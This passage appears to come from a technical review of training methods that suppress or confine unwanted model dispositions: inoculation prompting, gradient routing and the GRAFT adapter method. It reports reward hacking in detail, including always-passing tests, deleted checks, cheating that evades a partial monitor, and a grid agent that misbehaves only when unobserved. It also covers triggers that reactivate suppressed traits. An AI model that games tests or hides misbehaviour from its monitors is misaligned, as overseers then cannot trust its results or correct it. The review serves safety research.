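| Model | What the data taught | Another model's responses | Its own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | wrong trivia answers | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | wrong trivia answers | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | wrong trivia answers | 16.1% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | insecure code for teaching | 8.0% | 0% |

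On-policy data helped a lot in two cases, somewhat in one, and hardly at all for Qwen3-32B. For GPT-4.1 on trivia, it also stopped similar and opposite prompts from working as triggers, so only the exact training prompt still did.

Reasoning before answering also lowered the rate. Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on wrong answers that Qwen3-32B had produced after reasoning in writing. Under the training prompt, the rate was 3.1% with the reasoning included in the training data and 6.3% with it deleted, compared with 18.4% for answers produced without reasoning. The written reasoning often gives a harmless explanation for the lie, such as that the user wants a wrong answer, so it may act as extra inoculation. But including it explains only part of the improvement, because the rate was far below 18.4% even when it was deleted.

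These results may partly explain why MacDiarmid and colleagues had more success with inoculation at Anthropic, where it reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%. Their models learned from their own attempts and reasoned throughout. However, they did not test the models with the inoculation prompt restored, and Dubiński and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning, so comparing the two studies does not show how strong a trigger remains in the production setting.

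### When any fixed prompt will do

If a developer trains a model with one prompt and tests it with another, a trait can look weaker merely because the prompt has changed. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, examined how often this explains the success of inoculation. They repeated seven experimental setups from the two original papers on the method and added prompts unrelated to the traits, such as a fact about Venus or a statement that the assistant designs perfume.

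In one setup, the training responses were in French and playful. A fixed request for playfulness suppressed both the playfulness and the French, and irrelevant prompts could suppress traits too. In three setups that produce emergent misalignment (bad medical advice, insecure code and reward hacking), at least some irrelevant prompts moderately reduced the misalignment. For insecure code, training with one bland system prompt and testing with another reduced it considerably. But with answers in capitalized Spanish, irrelevant prompts made both traits carry over more strongly to new questions.

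As a remedy, they replaced the fixed inoculation prompt with up to several thousand rephrasings, so that no exact wording appeared in every example. When the responses were in French and in capitals, this brought back the French and left the capitals suppressed, as a developer would want. In most of the other setups, the unwanted trait came back too. Rephrasing eliminated the reduction in misalignment for insecure code, and most of it for reward hacking. Every rephrasing still asked for the unwanted trait, so the fixed wording had probably caused much of the earlier suppression. Riché and Warncke caution that rephrasing may also weaken inoculation itself, by making it harder for the model to quickly connect the trait with the request.

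They also warn that the results can be misread when an inoculation prompt asks for exactly what the training data teach, such as harmful medical advice. Such a prompt leaves the model almost nothing to learn, good or bad, instead of selecting what it learns. Their experiments used one training run for each data point, so the smaller differences are unreliable, and the attempt to repeat the Python setup was inconclusive.

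### Learned less, or learned behind a switch?

Inoculation could make the model learn less of the unwanted behavior, or it could make the model learn the behavior but show it only under certain prompts. Testing without the inoculation prompt can't distinguish these explanations, because the model would misbehave less often in both cases. A better test is to train one model with inoculation and another without it, then give both the inoculation prompt. The inoculated model should misbehave less than the other if inoculation reduces learning, and at least as often if inoculation only makes the behavior depend on the prompt.

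*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, supports the view that inoculation reduces how much of the unwanted trait a model learns. It covers three models with 6.9 billion parameters, one with ordinary pretraining and two with pretraining data chosen to favor aligned behavior. A strong inoculation prompt cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2% or 0.3% in all three. Prompts that asked for the unwanted trait gave more protection than placebo prompts that did not, so the change of input between training and test cannot explain all of the protection. Some protection remained even when the test included the inoculation prompt, whereas there would have been none if the prompt had only become a switch for the trait.

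An experiment by Dubiński and colleagues suggests what the balance depends on. For each trivia question, they collected wrong answers from five models and ranked the five answers by how probable they were under the model to be trained. This gave them five training sets, ranging from text the model might have written itself to text it was unlikely to write. They trained models on each set with and without inoculation, then tested them under the inoculation prompt, which had produced no misaligned answers in the original models.

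Without inoculation, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave between 17.9% and 24.9% misaligned answers, depending on the training set. With inoculation, it gave 0.2% after training on the most probable answers, and nearly all of that protection came from reduced learning. After training on the second-least probable answers, it gave 8.7%, still between half and two-thirds lower than without inoculation. For Qwen3-32B, the rate with inoculation rose from 2.7% to 15.8% between the same two training sets, and the higher rate was about as bad as without inoculation. By then, almost all of its protection came from leaving out the prompt.

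This fits the usual explanation of inoculation. If the responses are still unlikely given the prompt, the model has something left to learn, and it can learn to give those responses only when the prompt is present. The Hitler persona is an extreme case, since it almost always appears with the prompt and almost never without it.

There is no single figure for how much of inoculation's effect comes from conditioning. Riché and Warncke could not give one, although they believe that inoculation which works well is mainly genuine. Their results and those of Dubiński and colleagues make conditioning the safer assumption when a developer fine-tunes on another model's responses under one fixed prompt. Reduced learning becomes more plausible when the model writes its own training responses under the prompt.

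### Using a token as the switch anyway

A developer who wants an adjustable disposition can accept that the model learns the behavior conditionally, since a token can only switch on a behavior the model has learned. The condition does need to be narrow, so that the behavior appears only with the intended prompt. The experiments show that this prompt usually turns the behavior on, but they give much less assurance that the behavior stays off without it.

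The developer can at least test for this with prompts that use the topics, formats and phrases of the marked text, and with negations and near-synonyms of the token's description. A clean result on standard questions is weak evidence, as the 22.3% under the coding prompt shows. But if the bad examples entered the data by accident, the developer will not know which cues to try.

Training can also teach the model when not to show the behavior. *Don't Inoculate Everything* sets aside a few clean examples, 5% of the data, and repeats them under varied harmless prompts until they make up 25% of the training data. Across five pairs of traits, when prompts did not ask for the unwanted trait, the resulting models showed it no more often than models trained only on clean examples. Using a single neutral prompt for all the clean examples helped less than varying the prompts. Bad examples mistakenly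 included among the clean ones quickly brought the unwanted trait back, while clean examples mistakenly given the inoculation prompt did little harm, so it is safer to treat uncertain examples as bad.

The same work adds a password to the inoculation prompt for the bad examples and wrong passwords to some clean examples. The password is a rare word that the model reads as one token. The trained models showed the unwanted trait far more often with the right password than with any wrong one, and a reserved token with no earlier meaning worked about as well as a rare word. In some settings, the password also brought out part of the trait under a neutral prompt. That is a weakness if the developer wants the trait to require both the password and the prompt, but it is close to the desired behavior for a token meant to act as a switch on its own. Inoculating with an adapter instead of a prompt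 is another way to reduce unintended triggers.

A developer who no longer wants the switch can train it away. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) collect about 200 responses that an inoculated model gives without its inoculation prompt, then train the model to give the same responses to the same questions with the prompt restored. In a post on this experiment, Gautam and Shah report results for three models that had been trained on dangerous sports advice. Their misalignment under the restored prompt fell from 28.9–40.4% to nearly zero, while training on the same number of ordinary instruction examples only partly reduced it. The consistency training also removed most of the effect of paraphrased prompts, although a plain instruction to be malicious and evil still worked to some extent on the models trained on medical and financial advice.

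This disables the intended trigger along with the unintended ones, so the developer can no longer turn the disposition back up. The developer could try to keep the token working by leaving it out of the training and using only nearby prompts. But the training also weakened the effect of paraphrases it had not included, so it might weaken the token's effect too.

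## How can training confine a disposition to parameters that can be removed?

An unintended trigger can activate a disposition because the disposition is stored in the shared weights, where any input might activate it. Parameter-side localization is meant to keep the disposition out of those weights from the start by confining it to designated parameters.

A simple method is to train the model on everything except the unwanted material, freeze its weights, and then train an adapter on that material. Removing the adapter leaves a model that was never trained on the material. But this works only if the developer has found all of it, because anything they missed has already changed the shared weights. Gradient routing's main appeal is that it seems to work better when some of the unwanted material is unlabeled.

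### Blocking part of an update

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Gradient Routing*. To work out how each parameter should change, training goes backward through the network from the loss. Let v be a number that the network computes on the way to its output, such as the output of one neuron, and let g(v) be the gradient of the loss at v. Ordinary training gets g(v) from the numbers u that the network computes directly from v:

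g(v) = Σᵤ g(u) · ∂u/∂v

Gradient routing multiplies each term by a weight α that the developer chooses for each kind of training example:

g(v) = Σᵤ αᵤ · g(u) · ∂u/∂v

Setting every α to 1 gives ordinary training. An α of 0 blocks the update along its path, and a negative α reverses it. The α values apply only on the backward pass, so every part of the network still contributes to the prediction.

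In the simplest case, the developer multiplies the finished gradient by a list m of zeros and ones, one for each parameter:

θ ← θ − η · m · ∇L(θ)

For an example of the unwanted material, m is 1 for the designated parameters and 0 for all the others.

An early experiment by Cloud and colleagues suggested that routing affects more than the examples it covers. In a model with 303 million parameters, they routed only the word "California". In most layers, the gradient for predicting that word could flow through only one of the many numbers that each layer passes to the next. After training, that number was linked most closely to "California", but also to "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas", which they had not routed. Adding a constant to it made the model write about California.

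They then tried to remove a capability. They trained a model with 28 million parameters on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned trees, forests or woodland, and added 64 neurons to each of the first five layers. On words typical of the tree stories, the added neurons learned normally, but they weakened or partly reversed the updates to the original neurons in those layers. After training, they deleted the added neurons and repaired some of the damage by training briefly on 64 other stories. When some of the tree stories had no label, this method raised the loss on tree stories more than filtering did. It also made the model worse at the other stories, and the more text they routed, the worse it became.

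When given an opening about a big oak tree, the ablated model wrote broken sentences, while a model trained without tree stories wrote fluently about a shiny character called Bob.

Cloud and colleagues found the same problem in a model with 700 million parameters. They routed 20 words and word pieces related to virology to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on text about virology, but by 1.94 on ordinary educational web pages. Evidently the rest of the network had come to rely on those neurons. The removal became selective only after some further training on ordinary text.

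### Routing a behavior on a small grid

Cloud and colleagues also routed a behavior in a reinforcement learning experiment, using a network of only 273,000 parameters. An agent moves around a five-by-five grid in which one randomly chosen square holds a diamond and another holds a ghost. The episode ends when the agent reaches either one or after 32 steps. The developer wants the agent to go to the diamond but often can't tell which of the two it has reached. Each of the two squares has a flag, visible to the agent, that shows whether the developer will find out what the agent reached there. The agent could therefore learn to go to the diamond only when the developer will find out.

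The network contains two modules, called experts, and a gate that decides how much each expert contributes to a move:

output = Γ · (diamond expert) + (1 − Γ) · (ghost expert)

The agent earns the same reward for reaching the ghost square or the diamond square. When the developer learns which one it reached, only that square's expert receives the update, and the gate learns to favor that expert. In all other episodes, all parameters train normally. After training, Cloud and colleagues removed the ghost expert by fixing Γ at 1.

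The resulting agent did reasonably well even when each flag had only a 1% chance of being on. At 5%, it did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much labeling. One of those methods punished the agent for known visits to the ghost and rewarded every other arrival. That agent learned to avoid the ghost when the flag was on, but to visit the ghost when the flag was off and the ghost was closer. Routing avoids this because the labels never affect the reward, so the agent gets no extra reward for behaving differently when the flag is off.

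This result concerns a disposition, since nothing in the agent's input asks it to seek the ghost. The ghost expert may have held both the tendency to go to the ghost and the ability to find it, and the experiment does not separate the two. The ablated agent almost never headed for the ghost, but it still walked into the ghost when the ghost lay on the shortest path to the diamond, because removing the attraction had not given the agent a reason to avoid it.

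### Three kinds of training data

In December 2025, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) published an improved version called Selective Gradient Masking in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They designate a small part of every layer, such as one of its 32 attention heads (units that combine information from different words) and 64 of its 2,048 neurons. They then divide the training data into three kinds:

| Training data | Forward pass | Backward pass | Parameters that change |
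|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled as unwanted | Normal | Gradients of all other parameters set to zero | Designated ones only |
| Unlabeled | Normal | Normal | All |
| Labeled as wanted | Designated parameters set to zero | Normal | All except the designated ones |

On text labeled as unwanted, the whole network makes the prediction, but training updates only the designated parameters. On text labeled as wanted, the network trains with those parameters switched off, as they will be after ablation. This should keep the rest of the network from relying on them the way it did in the virology test. Unlabeled text, which makes up most of the data, updates all the parameters, so developers can leave a document unlabeled if they are unsure how to classify it.

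Shilov and colleagues also changed where gradients are blocked. Cloud and colleagues had blocked them at the outputs of neurons, which stops a neuron's incoming connections from learning from the unwanted text but not its outgoing ones. Blocking there also distorts the gradients of everything earlier in the network, because those gradients pass through the blocked neurons. Selective Gradient Masking avoids both problems by calculating all the gradients normally and then setting those for the protected parameters to zero.

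### Removing Spanish and biology

Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on 1.2 billion tokens of children's stories, in English and in Spanish translation, so that they could control exactly which labels were missing. They wanted to remove the model's Spanish. They labeled a quarter of the English stories as wanted, left the rest unlabeled, and hid the labels of a varying share of the Spanish stories.

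Ablation can make a model assign extremely low probabilities to Spanish words, which would raise the loss even if the model still knew Spanish. The researchers therefore trained a small correction to each word's score, using text in both languages, before measuring the loss. After this correction, the Spanish loss was still higher with Selective Gradient Masking than with filtering whenever any labels were missing. The difference was large because filtering left the unlabeled Spanish in the training data, and even a little of it taught the model a lot. With 1% of the labels missing, masking removed Spanish almost as well as a perfect filter. The masked model's English was slightly worse, about as good as the filtered model's was four-fifths of the way through training.

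Masking has no advantage over filtering when the labels are perfect. Its advantage was greatest when the developer had found about 40% to 80% of the Spanish text.

The second experiment used the natural labeling errors in Wikipedia. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. An automatic classifier gave each article only one topic, so biology could also appear in articles with other labels, such as medicine. A weak filter, used as a baseline, removed only the articles labeled as biology. A strict filter also removed those labeled as medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

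They expressed the results as compute penalties. A penalty of 95% means a model trained on all the articles would have reached the same loss with 5% of the training compute.

| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

A developer would want a high number in the first column and low numbers in the other two. Masking removed the most biology knowledge and kept much more knowledge of related subjects than the strict filter. But it did worse than the weak filter on those subjects and worse than both filters on general knowledge. The filters' penalties for general knowledge are negative because the compute saved on biology went to training on other articles. The pattern was similar when Shilov and colleagues removed military history instead.

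An adjustable model also needs to perform well before ablation, since the developer may want to keep the material. With the standard settings, the model had an 85% penalty on biology even with the designated parameters attached, so it had never learned the subject well. A looser version gave biology more neurons and let training on biology also update the word representations and some of the connections between layers. This cut the penalty before ablation to 30%, and ablation still raised it to 88%. The developer has to trade off how well the model knows the material before ablation against how completely ablation removes it.

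### How much leaks out

Shilov and colleagues define leakage by asking how much Spanish an ordinary model would need to read to reach the same Spanish loss as the ablated model. They divide that amount by the amount of unlabeled Spanish in the masked model's training data:

leakage = (Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need) / (unlabeled Spanish tokens in training)

In one run, 20% of the Spanish tokens (144 million) were unlabeled. After ablation, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on all the English and 965,000 Spanish tokens. Dividing 965,000 by 144 million gives a leakage of about 0.007. With filtering, leakage is 1 by definition, because the model learns from all the text that the filter misses.

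They repeated this with models of 8, 18, 34 and 64 million parameters, increasing the training data with model size. Larger models leaked less at every level of missing labels. For the largest, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabeled. The trend is encouraging, but all four models are tiny, and stories in another language may be easier to separate than most material. Even a low leakage rate can let through a lot of text if a large enough share of a large dataset is unlabeled.

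### A separate module for each subject

Selective Gradient Masking gives the developer one removable part. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) give each subject its own, with a method called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). Each layer has a large core module that is always on and several small auxiliary modules, which the developer can switch on or off. For an input h, the output of these modules together is

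h_out = Σᵢ mᵢ Eᵢ(h)

where Eᵢ is the i-th module and mᵢ is 1 if it is on and 0 if it is off. The core is E₁, so m₁ is always 1. This part of a layer works on each token separately. The attention heads and the word representations belong to the shared part of the network and train together with the core.

Three settings control the training:

- The auxiliary spread, p_as, applies when the model reads text on a labeled subject, such as virology. The core and the virology module are both on, and the module always learns. The core learns too, but only with probability p_as.
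- The core robustness, p_cr, applies to general text. The core always learns. With probability p_cr, one auxiliary module chosen at random is also on and learns as well, so that the core gets used to working with or without the modules.
- The auxiliary factor, p_af, sets how often the model sees each labeled subject. A value of 3 means three times as often as the subject occurs in the data.

GRAM is therefore less strict than Selective Gradient Masking, in which labeled text never updates the rest of the network. In GRAM's main experiment, p_as was 0.5, so half of the labeled batches also updated the core.

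To compare models, Roland and colleagues use a compute ratio. They first train an ordinary baseline model on all the data and record how its loss on each subject falls over time. Let s(ℓ) be the number of steps that the baseline needed to reach a loss of ℓ on a given subject. The compute ratio of another model on that subject is

CR = s(loss of the model) / s(final loss of the baseline)

If the baseline trained for 10,000 steps and another model ends with the virology loss that the baseline had at step 6,000, the other model's compute ratio for virology is 0.6. The ratio should be near 1 for subjects the developer keeps and as low as possible for subjects they remove. Even for removed subjects, it rarely gets close to 0, because a model that has never read a virology paper can still predict most of the ordinary words in one.

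When Roland and colleagues raised p_as from 0 to 1 on children's stories sorted by topic, the average ratio rose from 0.88 to 1.04 on retained topics and from 0.69 to 0.89 on removed ones. Letting the core learn from labeled text thus helps the model when the module is on but weakens the removal when it is off. Values of p_cr near the middle of the range worked best. At 0, switching on a module made the model worse at general stories, and at 1 the core depended so much on the modules that it performed badly without them.

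With moderate settings, a model with 26 million parameters scored 0.95 on retained topics and 0.77 on removed ones, close to the 0.96 and 0.78 scored by models trained separately on filtered data. In one sample, a boy hears a strange whirring outside his home before dawn. With the alien-encounter module on, he meets a small glowing alien, and without it he sees tiny robots working in the fields.

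The larger experiment trained an 800-million-parameter model on about 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. The training data also included 40 million tokens on each of four subjects that can be useful or dangerous: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Each subject had a module with 49 million parameters.

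Roland and colleagues compared this model with five filtered models, one trained without any of the four subjects and the others with one subject each. GRAM came close to the filtered models on general text, retained subjects and removed subjects, using about a fifth of the training compute. A simple method, training LoRA adapters on top of a frozen model trained only on the general text, also came close. But attaching all four adapters at once made performance worse, whereas the GRAM modules still worked well together. With four modules, the developer can choose among 16 combinations.

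They can also turn a module partly on, by multiplying its output by a number t between 0 and 1:

h_out = core(h) + t · module(h)

As t increased from 0 to 1, the compute ratio on the module's subject rose steadily to about 1, while the ratio on general text barely changed. LoRA adapters allowed the same control. If a disposition behaved like this, a developer could set its strength after training without changing any weights. However, the experiment measured only how well the model predicted text on each subject.

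Roland and colleagues also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, increasing the data in proportion. As the models grew, the compute ratio on the removed subjects fell for both filtering and GRAM. This is probably because a small model improves on virology papers mostly by learning ordinary language, which it can also learn from general text, while a large baseline model goes on to learn virology itself. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM did unexpectedly well on the subject it kept. Roland and colleagues attribute this to a change in how they combined updates, which they had not offset by lowering p_af. They trained only one model per method at each of the two largest sizes.

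### When half the labels are missing

The LoRA method matched GRAM when every document on the four subjects had a label. Roland and colleagues then removed half the labels at random and repeated the comparison with models of 400 million parameters. Filtering and LoRA had to treat unlabeled text as general text. GRAM kept the core and all the modules on for unlabeled text, so all of them learned from it.

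With all four subjects removed, GRAM had a compute ratio of 0.60 on them, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. On general text, it scored 0.96, while filtering scored 0.99. GRAM therefore removed much more of the four subjects but did slightly worse on general text. Getting good results required shrinking the core slightly and making each module about an eighth of its former size. The experiment tested only the model with all four modules off, so it does not show how well the small modules worked when they were on.

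### How designated parameters might absorb unlabeled text

The training rule doesn't send unlabeled text to the designated parameters, but they can still reduce what the rest of the network learns from it. Cloud and colleagues called this effect absorption. They proposed that labeled examples first teach the designated parameters something useful for a whole subject. Those parameters then help predict unlabeled text on that subject, which leaves the rest of the network with less to learn.

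A model with two parameters shows how this could work. It multiplies its input x by a + b, where b is designated, and the correct output for x = 1 is 1. Suppose that labeled examples have already raised b to 0.9, while a is still 0. An unlabeled example now updates both. If the loss is half the squared error, the update to a is

η · (1 − (a + b)x) · x

With x = 1, the remaining error is 0.1, so a moves by 0.1η. If b had still been 0, the error would have been 1 and a would have moved by η, ten times as far.

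More unlabeled examples move a and b by equal amounts until they add up to 1, which leaves a at 0.05 and b at 0.95. Ablating b then cuts the output from 1 to 0.05. Without the labeled examples, both parameters would have ended at 0.5, and ablation would have removed only half the output. A filtered model has no b, so the same unlabeled examples would raise a to 1.

This is close to the explanation of inoculation prompting, with b in place of the prompt. Ward and colleagues call this effect inoculation, because b makes the updates to a smaller without changing a's share of the total update. They call it absorption when a's share shrinks too, which can happen when each part has more than one layer. Suppose the output is (a₁a₂ + b₁b₂)x, where a₁ and a₂ are both 0.1 and b₁ and b₂ are both 0.9. The update to a₁ is proportional to a₂ and the update to b₁ is proportional to b₂, so b₁ moves nine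 times as far as a₁.

Both versions require the designated parameters to be on when the model trains on unlabeled text. This would explain why the LoRA method did badly with half the labels missing, since the adapters did not exist yet when the main model trained on that text. Cloud and colleagues saw a similar failure with DEMix, an older design in which each layer has a separate module for each kind of text and uses only one at a time. When any labels were missing, deleting the module for tree stories did not make the model worse at them.

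Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption directly by measuring the gradients in their bilingual model with all masking switched off. Spanish text produced much larger updates to the designated parameters than English text did, as the explanation predicts. But updates to the other parameters were only slightly larger for English than for Spanish. If only the size of the updates mattered, these parameters should have learned more from unlabeled Spanish than they did, so direction may matter too. Ward and colleagues found no strong separation of this kind in exploratory tests with small models.

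Routing has worked despite missing labels in several experiments, but Roland and colleagues offer absorption only as a candidate explanation for their result and have not tested it. This makes it hard for a developer to predict when absorption will fail. In most of these tests, the unlabeled text was a random sample of the same material as the labeled text. But a classifier is more likely to miss documents that look different, and the designated parameters may not help to predict those documents.

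### From knowledge to dispositions

All these experiments except the one in the small grid removed knowledge or other capabilities. The scores measure how well a model predicts Spanish or text about biology and virology, not how it tends to behave. However, *Selective modularity*, a research agenda that builds on gradient routing, describes possible versions of a model with different dispositions for different users.

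Cloud and colleagues guessed that dispositions would be easier to confine than capabilities, which are hard to confine because they overlap. A security researcher and a criminal hacker need many of the same skills, so training may not be able to put the dangerous skills in separate parameters, and removing them may damage the useful ones. But the researcher does not share the hacker's disposition to attack other people's computers.

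Removing the disposition is the harder step, in their view. If a module determined what the model does in some situations, another part of the network has to take over when the module is removed, and training may never have prepared that part for those situations. A developer can repair the damage from removing a capability by training the model further, but after removing a disposition, the same repair might bring it back unless the developer chooses the training examples carefully.

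Later training is also a problem for GRAM. Roland and colleagues stopped after pretraining and do not know whether instruction tuning or reinforcement learning would preserve the separation between the modules or erode it. This uncertainty matters even more for dispositions than for knowledge of virology, because developers shape most of an assistant's behavior during post-training.

It is also less obvious what to label. If a document about cheating conveys both knowledge and a disposition, routing the whole document sends both to the same parameters, and removing those parameters could remove both. In reinforcement learning, the developer can label the model's actions instead of the text it trains on, as Cloud and colleagues did on the grid and Ward and colleagues did with language models.

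## What happens when both methods are tried on the same unwanted behavior?

In October 2026, Ward and colleagues released a direct comparison of the two methods on reward hacking. They trained a model on the same game with an inoculation prompt and, separately, with a form of gradient routing they call GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning).

GRAFT is meant for cases where the scoring rule is flawed and the developer's monitor catches only some of the cheating. It leaves the scores unchanged and uses the monitor's flags only to decide which parameters to update on each answer. Subtracting points from flagged answers instead can teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses, because those answers still get the full score.

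### One training step

Ward and colleagues freeze a trained model and add two adapters of equal size to every layer, a retain adapter and a forget adapter. Each one adds some neurons alongside the layer's own:

output = N(x) + r(x) + f(x)

where N is the layer's original block of neurons, r is the retain adapter and f is the forget adapter. Both adapters output zero at first. The forget adapter holds the designated parameters, so the developer deletes it after training and keeps everything else. One training step works like this:

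1. With both adapters on, the model writes several answers to each problem, and the flawed rule scores them.
2. The monitor flags the answers it recognizes as cheating.
3. For each answer, the training code computes an advantage, which sets how strongly to raise or lower that answer's probability. It is the answer's score minus the average score of the unflagged answers to the same problem, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores for that problem.
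4. Unflagged answers update both adapters. Flagged answers update only the forget adapter, at double strength.
5. With only the retain adapter on, the model also answers some "anchor" problems that offer no way to cheat, and these answers update the retain adapter.

Suppose four answers to a problem score 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the monitor flags the first. The unflagged answers average 1/3, and the standard deviation of all four scores is 0.5. The flagged answer and the honest success each get an advantage of (1 − 1/3)/0.5, or about 1.33, and each failure gets −0.67. The three unflagged advantages add up to zero. If the average had included the flagged answer, they would have been 1, −1 and −1, and the negative advantages would have outweighed the positive one in the retain adapter's training.

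The doubling in step 4 makes up for the update that the retain adapter misses. Without it, the model would learn flagged cheating more slowly than unflagged cheating, and the monitor would again act as a penalty. Adam, the usual optimizer, rescales each parameter's steps, which would cancel the doubling, so Ward and colleagues calculate the rescaling as if there were no routing.

They also avoid LoRA for the two adapters. Two LoRA adapters on the same weight matrix W produce W + Δ₁ + Δ₂. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ could be any matrices, the loss would have the same gradient for both, so every unflagged answer would change them identically. Low rank weakens this effect, but LoRA still separated the behaviors less well in their tests.

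Unflagged cheating updates both adapters, so the method relies on the forget adapter to limit what the retain adapter learns from it. This could happen through absorption or an effect like inoculation. In reinforcement learning, the model may also never develop ways of cheating that the monitor misses, because it has less to gain from them if it already earns the full score by cheating in ways the monitor catches.

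### Cheating at an arithmetic game

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. In each problem, the model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 98 from 44, 19 and 35. It submitted both a solution and the code to test it, and earned the full score if the solution passed. It could therefore cheat by writing a test that always passes, deleting the check that each number was used once, or changing the problem to an easier one. The monitor flagged every always-passing test and nothing else.

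Ward and colleagues first fine-tuned the model so that it already cheated in 4.7% of its answers, which made its later behavior more consistent from run to run. They then compared GRAFT with six alternatives. One of them, preventative steering, adds a fixed vector v to the network's internal state h during training:

h ← h + αv

The vector is the average state over responses that cheat minus the average over responses that don't, and α sets its strength. Like an inoculation prompt, the vector brings out the unwanted behavior during training, and the developer removes the vector afterward.

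| Training | Cheating afterward | Skill at the game |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | In most answers | Far below the starting model, as two of three runs collapsed |
| Penalty for flagged answers | No always-passing tests, but about 26% of answers deleted the number check | Improved |
| Inoculation prompting | Reduced but not eliminated | Lower than with GRAFT |
| Preventative steering | Reduced but not eliminated | Lower than with GRAFT |
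| Anchor problems only | None learned | Slightly improved |
| Both adapters without routing | About 22% of answers | About the same as with GRAFT |
| GRAFT | Nearly none | About 16 points above the starting model |

Before ablation, the GRAFT model used always-passing tests in up to 38% of its answers. After ablation, it cheated in 1.6% of its answers, counting every kind of cheating and averaging over eight runs. The prompts never asked for cheating, so these rates measure the model's disposition to cheat. A developer who could see only the scores and the monitor's flags would have preferred the model trained with a penalty to the alternatives, even though that model cheated in 28% of its answers.

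The comparison slightly favors GRAFT because Ward and colleagues tuned the learning rate for GRAFT but did not tune it separately for inoculation, although they did report the best of several inoculation prompts. The extra anchor problems probably do not explain the difference in cheating, because in three runs without them, the model cheated only 0.4% of the time and learned the game nearly as well.

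GRAFT's advantage over inoculation prompting disappeared when, on half of the problems, cheating earned no reward and the model was told that the test was read-only. Models trained with each method then played about equally well, and inoculation prompting left as little cheating on the other problems as GRAFT did. The problems with no reward for cheating presumably kept each model practicing arithmetic even if it cheated whenever it could. That would explain the equal skill, but not why inoculation prompting suppressed cheating so much better than before.

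Cheating also spread to coding problems that the models had not trained on for reward. On hackable problems from LeetCode, a collection of programming exercises, the starting model cheated 11.5% of the time. The rate was about 25% after inoculation prompting. After GRAFT, it was 9.9% with the forget adapter removed and 39.6% with it attached, mostly because the model wrote the visible test's expected answers straight into its solution. The arithmetic game had not allowed this, so the forget adapter had evidently learned more than one way to cheat. The comparison isn't quite neutral, because GRAFT's anchor problems also came from LeetCode, but the pattern was similar on another set of programming problems.

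The disposition in the forget adapter could still depend on the input. When Ward and colleagues made the prompts less like those in training, the model cheated about as often as the starting model in four of five variants, even before ablation. Ablation then lowered its task performance by 3 to 7 points.

### Smaller and larger tests

Ward and colleagues also trained a model of 135 million parameters on six simple exercises: repeating a phrase, adding, sorting, and answering questions about cities and objects (one with a persona in the prompt). On half of the prompts in each exercise, the model received extra reward for a bad habit. In the exercise about the color of a banana, the monitor flagged "actually", "exactly" and "quite" but missed "indeed". Penalizing flagged answers trained the model to use "indeed" consistently.

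GRAFT reduced cheating more than penalties or filtering did, and the resulting models were better at the exercises than the starting model. GRAFT often reduced cheating considerably even when the monitor flagged only a tenth of the cases it could recognize. These tests did not include inoculation prompting.

Performance on the exercises depended on the anchors, which here were the same exercises with a penalty for flagged answers. Without them, the ablated model scored near zero on two exercises and below the starting model on a third. Results also depended on which kind of cheating the monitor missed. In the addition exercise, swapping the words it caught with those it missed produced a model that cheated about 60% of the time. In a harder version of the sorting exercise, the model learned to cheat on every prompt, leaving no honest answers to reinforce, and a penalty did slightly better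 than GRAFT.

A third experiment used Qwen3-32B and fixed examples of stronger models working on coding tasks. Half of the examples contained cheating, and Ward and colleagues labeled a fifth of those. They compared GRAFT with two inoculation prompts, an inoculation adapter, perfect filtering and several other methods on 99 new tasks. With most methods, the model cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks when nothing asked it to cheat, too few to show which method best controls the disposition.

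The differences were larger when the prompt told the model to find loopholes. The GRAFT model never cheated, while the untrained model and the one trained on perfectly filtered data each cheated on about 30% of tasks. The model whose adapters were both trained without routing cheated on about 80%. But these rates show how the models respond when told to cheat, and Ward and colleagues point out that refusing may be a fault, since the model is ignoring its instructions. They trained only one model with each method.

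### An adapter that already has the trait

*Inoculation Adapters*, published in June 2026, uses a removable adapter in place of an inoculation prompt. The method has three stages:

1. Train a LoRA adapter on examples of the unwanted trait alone.
2. Attach and freeze this adapter, then train a second one, the task adapter, on data that show both the wanted and the unwanted trait.
3. Discard the inoculation adapter and deploy the model with the task adapter.

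GRAFT also ends by removing an adapter, but its forget adapter starts out empty and learns the unwanted behavior from the training data. An inoculation adapter already has the behavior and supplies it while the task adapter trains, as an inoculation prompt would. Discarding the inoculation adapter removes nothing learned from the task data, so if the task adapter has picked up some of the unwanted trait anyway, that trait stays in the model.

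The two methods therefore need different preparation. A developer using GRAFT has to flag some of the bad examples in the training data, while one using an inoculation adapter needs no flags but must collect separate examples of the trait. Adapters trained on examples from unrelated conversations worked about as well as adapters trained on the same questions as the task data. What the adapter had learned still mattered, because a random frozen adapter hardly changed the result. An adapter trained on an irrelevant trait somewhat weakened both the wanted and the unwanted trait, much as irrelevant prompts did in Riché and Warncke's experiments.

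The researchers tested the method in nine setups:

| Model | Wanted trait | Unwanted trait |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | stating how confident it is | poetic style |
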